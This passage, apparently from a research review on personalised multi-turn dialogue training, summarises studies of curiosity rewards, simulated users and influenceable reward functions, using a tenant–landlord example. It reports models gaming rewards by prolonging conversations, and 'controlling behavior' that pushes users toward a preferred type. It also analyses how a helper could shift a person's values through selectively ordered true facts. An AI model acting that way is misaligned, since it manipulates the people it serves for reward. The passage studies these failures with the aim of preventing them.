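The penalties had the intended effect only after training. On a second set of questions, an untrained model that only read the penalties in its instructions asked more often as the penalty for asking rose. The trained model asked less often, including at penalties it had never seen. Berant and colleagues set the penalties themselves and leave inferring them from a user's behaviour to future work. A frightened tenant may have little patience for questions and a lot to lose from a wrong guess, so α can't be set from the tenant's impatience alone.

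### Rewarding what a model learns about the person

Instead of waiting for a better result, a trainer can directly reward a model for finding out what kind of person it is talking to. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, use a separate language model to estimate the probability of each type of user after every turn. The additional reward is

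reward for learning at turn t = probability of the true type after the turn − probability before it.

This resembles Auzina and colleagues' reward for getting closer to a right answer, but here the answer is a fact about the user. Wan and colleagues tried it in the simulated lessons used to test MTPO, where the teacher doesn't know how the student prefers to learn. The table shows how often Gemini 1.5 Pro chose each model trained with the additional reward over one trained without it.

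| Additional reward | Better personalized | Better conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in probability | 75% | 40% |
| Rise in log-probability | 74% | 58% |
| Current probability, paid at every turn | 63% | 41% |

Two of the three rewards made the lessons more personal but worse overall. The judge of overall quality didn't consider the student's preferred style, which may partly explain the conflict. Rewarding the current probability at every turn also taught the model to prolong conversations, because each extra turn added more reward. Rewarding only increases in the probability removed that incentive.

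Wan and colleagues cite a theorem that rewards of this type don't change which policy is best, but it requires a discount on later beliefs, so it doesn't quite cover the reward they used. In a conversation that ends, the rises in probability add up to the final probability minus the starting one, so the model still earns more by ending with a confident and correct guess. With two equally likely types and their weight of 9, the total can reach 4.5. A model helping a tenant would earn this even if both types of tenant ought to negotiate.

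The most worrying result came from rewarding the model for becoming more certain of the student's type, whether or not it was right. The model did best with students who liked hands-on activities and worst with those who liked stories. In one conversation, the student asked for stories and the model, as the teacher, insisted on a hands-on lesson. It pushed the student to look like one type, which Wan and colleagues call "controlling behavior." A helper with the same reward could become more certain of the tenant's aims by persuading the tenant to adopt them.

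Knowing the true type prevents this in training, but someone then has to define the types. Wan and colleagues also describe PReF, which is closer to the tenant's weighted sum. It treats each person's reward as a weighted sum of shared reward functions and estimates the weights from about ten comparisons. With only two options, one comparison would be enough. The lawyer would describe the consequences of suing and of negotiating, and the tenant would choose. Estimating the weights is more useful when there are many options, or when a trainer wants to score many dialogues with the same person.

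### Simulated askers and real ones

All these methods train on simulated people, so their rewards are only as good as the simulation. To test simulations of this kind, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, half of them with a human assistant, and compared several simulated players with the recordings.

| Player | Error in predicting people's actions | House completed after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
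|---|---|---|---|
| Plans to maximise reward | 6.52 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitates people | 1.99 | 41% | 71% |
| Imitates people and plans | 2.20 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The error is for sessions with an assistant, and lower is better. A player that always planned well was too efficient and behaved least like a person. Pure imitation predicted individual actions best, but its small mistakes accumulated and it finished far less of the house than people did. Combining planning with imitation closely matched people on both measures. So a trainer who checks only whether a simulator's next reply looks realistic may miss that its conversations as a whole are unrealistic.

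The match was for building speed, however, and five people are a small sample. In a conversation, the important behaviour is what people leave out, what they misunderstand and whether they know what they want, which is harder to measure. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini copy the style of a user's earlier messages and behave like a typical user. The improvement carried over to their 201 participants, which shows that training in the simulation was useful but not that the simulated users behaved like real ones. In medicine, Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients did not predict how real people would fail.

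The simulated users also had a settled aim from the start. In the document task, the aim was a summary of an existing article. Berant and colleagues gave their simulated user one definite interpretation of the question, told it to reveal only what the assistant asked about, and discarded conversations in which the user ignored the assistant's answer. A tenant who says "unfair", however, may not yet have weights to reveal. Such a person can form their aims in response to being asked about them, and the way the helper asks may affect the answer.

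### Values that change during the dialogue

If the weights can change, the trainer has to decide which ones to use. Suppose the tenant starts with a weight of 0.3 on money and 0.7 on the relationship, so that negotiating is worth 7.1. A persuasive helper could convince the tenant that only money matters and recommend suing. Suing is worth 9 by the new weights but 3.4 by the original ones. A reward based on how satisfied the tenant is at the end therefore favours persuading the tenant to change weights.

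Simulated hindsight, which Liang and colleagues used to remove false optimism, wouldn't prevent this. The tenant would learn exactly what the lawsuit had achieved and would still judge it by the new weights.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse this problem in general. In their model, a person's reward function depends on their cognitive state, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI system's actions can change that state. They compare eight standards for judging the system.

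| Standard | Values that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's values at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to satisfy |
| Final | Values at the end | Ignores any earlier objection |
| Initial | Values at the start | Can block a legitimate change of mind |
| Natural shifts | Values the person would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping the person improve on them |
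| Constrained | Values at each moment, with no influence allowed on how they develop | May leave the system with almost nothing to do |
| Myopic | Values now, ignoring the future | Some influence works immediately |
| Privileged | One set of values that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Unambiguous | Every set of values the person could come to hold must find the result at least as good as inaction | May rule out everything except inaction |

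In one of their examples, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The first step has a reward of -100 by Bob's original values, but each further step has a reward of +100 by his new ones. If the system is rewarded for his satisfaction at each moment, it gets more reward by influencing him once it can plan at least three steps ahead.

Planning over shorter periods would remove that incentive but can create others. Clickbait raises a reader's interest immediately and damages trust only later, so a short-sighted system has more reason to use it. The helper may therefore still change the tenant's values even if its reward is limited to a single dialogue.

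Using the initial values can also go wrong, because people may regret getting what they initially wanted. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition would push him into that life and keep him there. Likewise, a tenant determined to punish the landlord might win in court and then spend years regretting the quarrel.

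The unambiguous standard avoids choosing among the tenant's possible values, but it can be very cautious. Suppose that doing nothing scores 0 for money and 6 for the relationship. Negotiating scores 5 and 8, so it passes under any weights. Suing fails, because a tenant with a weight of 0.3 on money would value it at 3.4 and doing nothing at 4.2. A tenant whose weight on money is 0.8, but who could come to hold the other weights, would therefore have to accept 5.6 from negotiating instead of 7.4 from suing. If negotiating lowered the relationship score to 5, it could fail too, leaving only doing nothing.

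### The case for informed judgement

Informed judgement offers a way to decide which changes in the tenant's weights should count. If the tenant cares less about the relationship after learning that the landlord is selling the building, the new weights should count, because the tenant would have held them from the start had they known about the sale. The new weights shouldn't count if the tenant cares less because the helper kept stirring up their anger. Using only the initial weights or only the final weights would treat both changes the same way.

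It also fits the reason people ask for help. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh say a buyer's offers reflect only "superficial preferences" when the seller knows more, as opposed to what the buyer would want with full information. Their marginal-value mechanism uses the asker's judgement after they have heard everything. A tenant may value the reassurance most only because they don't know that the other messages contain a solution.

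Carroll and colleagues classify this kind of standard as privileged. The same group includes coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to act on what people would want if they knew more. They object to such standards because somebody has to decide which values are correct.

### Paternalism

One objection to using informed judgement is that it lets a trainer overrule what real people say they want in favour of what they would hypothetically want if fully informed. If the tenant says that they want to negotiate, but a model calculates that a fully informed tenant would sue, the reward favours advice the tenant has rejected. The same difficulty appears in Carroll and colleagues' example of Alice, who asks an assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, then changes her mind and asks for fast food. Whether the assistant agrees or refuses, it overrides one of her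 requests.

Part of the answer is that the reward is based on the advice, and the tenant still makes the decision. They can hear the case for suing and choose to negotiate instead. But a policy trained to bring about the "informed" choice might learn to pressure the tenant or leave out the alternative. A trainer can reduce that incentive by rewarding how well the advice explains the options and their consequences, whichever option the tenant then picks. The tenant can also assign a weight to deciding for themselves, as they can to money.

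As a further safeguard, a lawyer with no stake in the result could take a sample of dialogues, explain the consequences to each tenant, and record what the tenant then prefers. If the model's estimate of the informed judgement often differs from these answers, the estimate is wrong, whatever the theory behind it. Like any deep evaluation, this would be expensive but would need only a small sample.

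### Indeterminacy

It may also be unclear what an informed tenant would want. Suppose the tenant hears about one neighbour who won in court and another who lost their home after a dispute. If the tenant hears about the win first, they end up with a weight of 0.70 on money, which makes suing worth 6.6 and negotiating 5.9. If they hear about the lost home first, the weight might settle at 0.55, which makes suing worth 5.4 and negotiating 6.35. The tenant knows the same facts either way, and being informed doesn't determine which order is right. It is also unclear how much knowledge is enough. Somebody who had sat through a hundred tenancy hearings would know more than the tenant, but might also have become a rather different person.

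Informed judgement is still useful despite this limit, because many comparisons don't depend on the exact weights. An empty reassurance is worth nothing whether the weight is 0.55 or 0.70, and a false statement of the law helps neither tenant. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous only when no single policy is best by every set of values the person could reach. A trainer could likewise give full credit where all plausible informed judgements agree. Where they disagree, the reward should not favour either recommendation, but it could still favour a reply that explains what the choice depends on, such as advice to sue if the money matters more and negotiate if the relationship does.

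### An assistant that changes what people want

Using the tenant's informed judgement doesn't remove the helper's incentive to change the tenant's preferences. If the trainer learns the informed weights from what the tenant says at the end, the helper can still raise its reward by moving the tenant towards weights that are easy to satisfy. It can do this using only true statements, by choosing which facts to mention and in what order.

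One solution is to measure the weights where the helper can't influence them. Someone other than the helper could ask the tenant for the weights before the dialogue and update them only for facts that an independent expert has checked. In the earlier example, the weights would stay at 0.3 and 0.7, and persuading the tenant to sue would lower the reward from 7.1 to 3.4. But the weights would then miss anything the tenant honestly reconsiders during the dialogue, unless the same person asks again afterwards.

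Carroll and colleagues show that fixed weights are limited even when the designer has chosen the correct values, because the best way to satisfy those values can be to turn the person into someone who no longer holds them, as with the poet. A tenant could sue for reasons they would endorse if fully informed, and end the case caring only about beating the landlord. Whether that counts against the advice depends on whether the tenant's later values also matter.

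Forbidding all influence would not make sense either. People go to teachers and therapists partly to change, and a calm conversation might rightly lead an angry tenant to care less about revenge. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematical example can describe welcome or unwelcome influence, depending on the story told about it, so nobody can tell the two apart from the mathematical structure alone. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a settled theory of whose preferences count.
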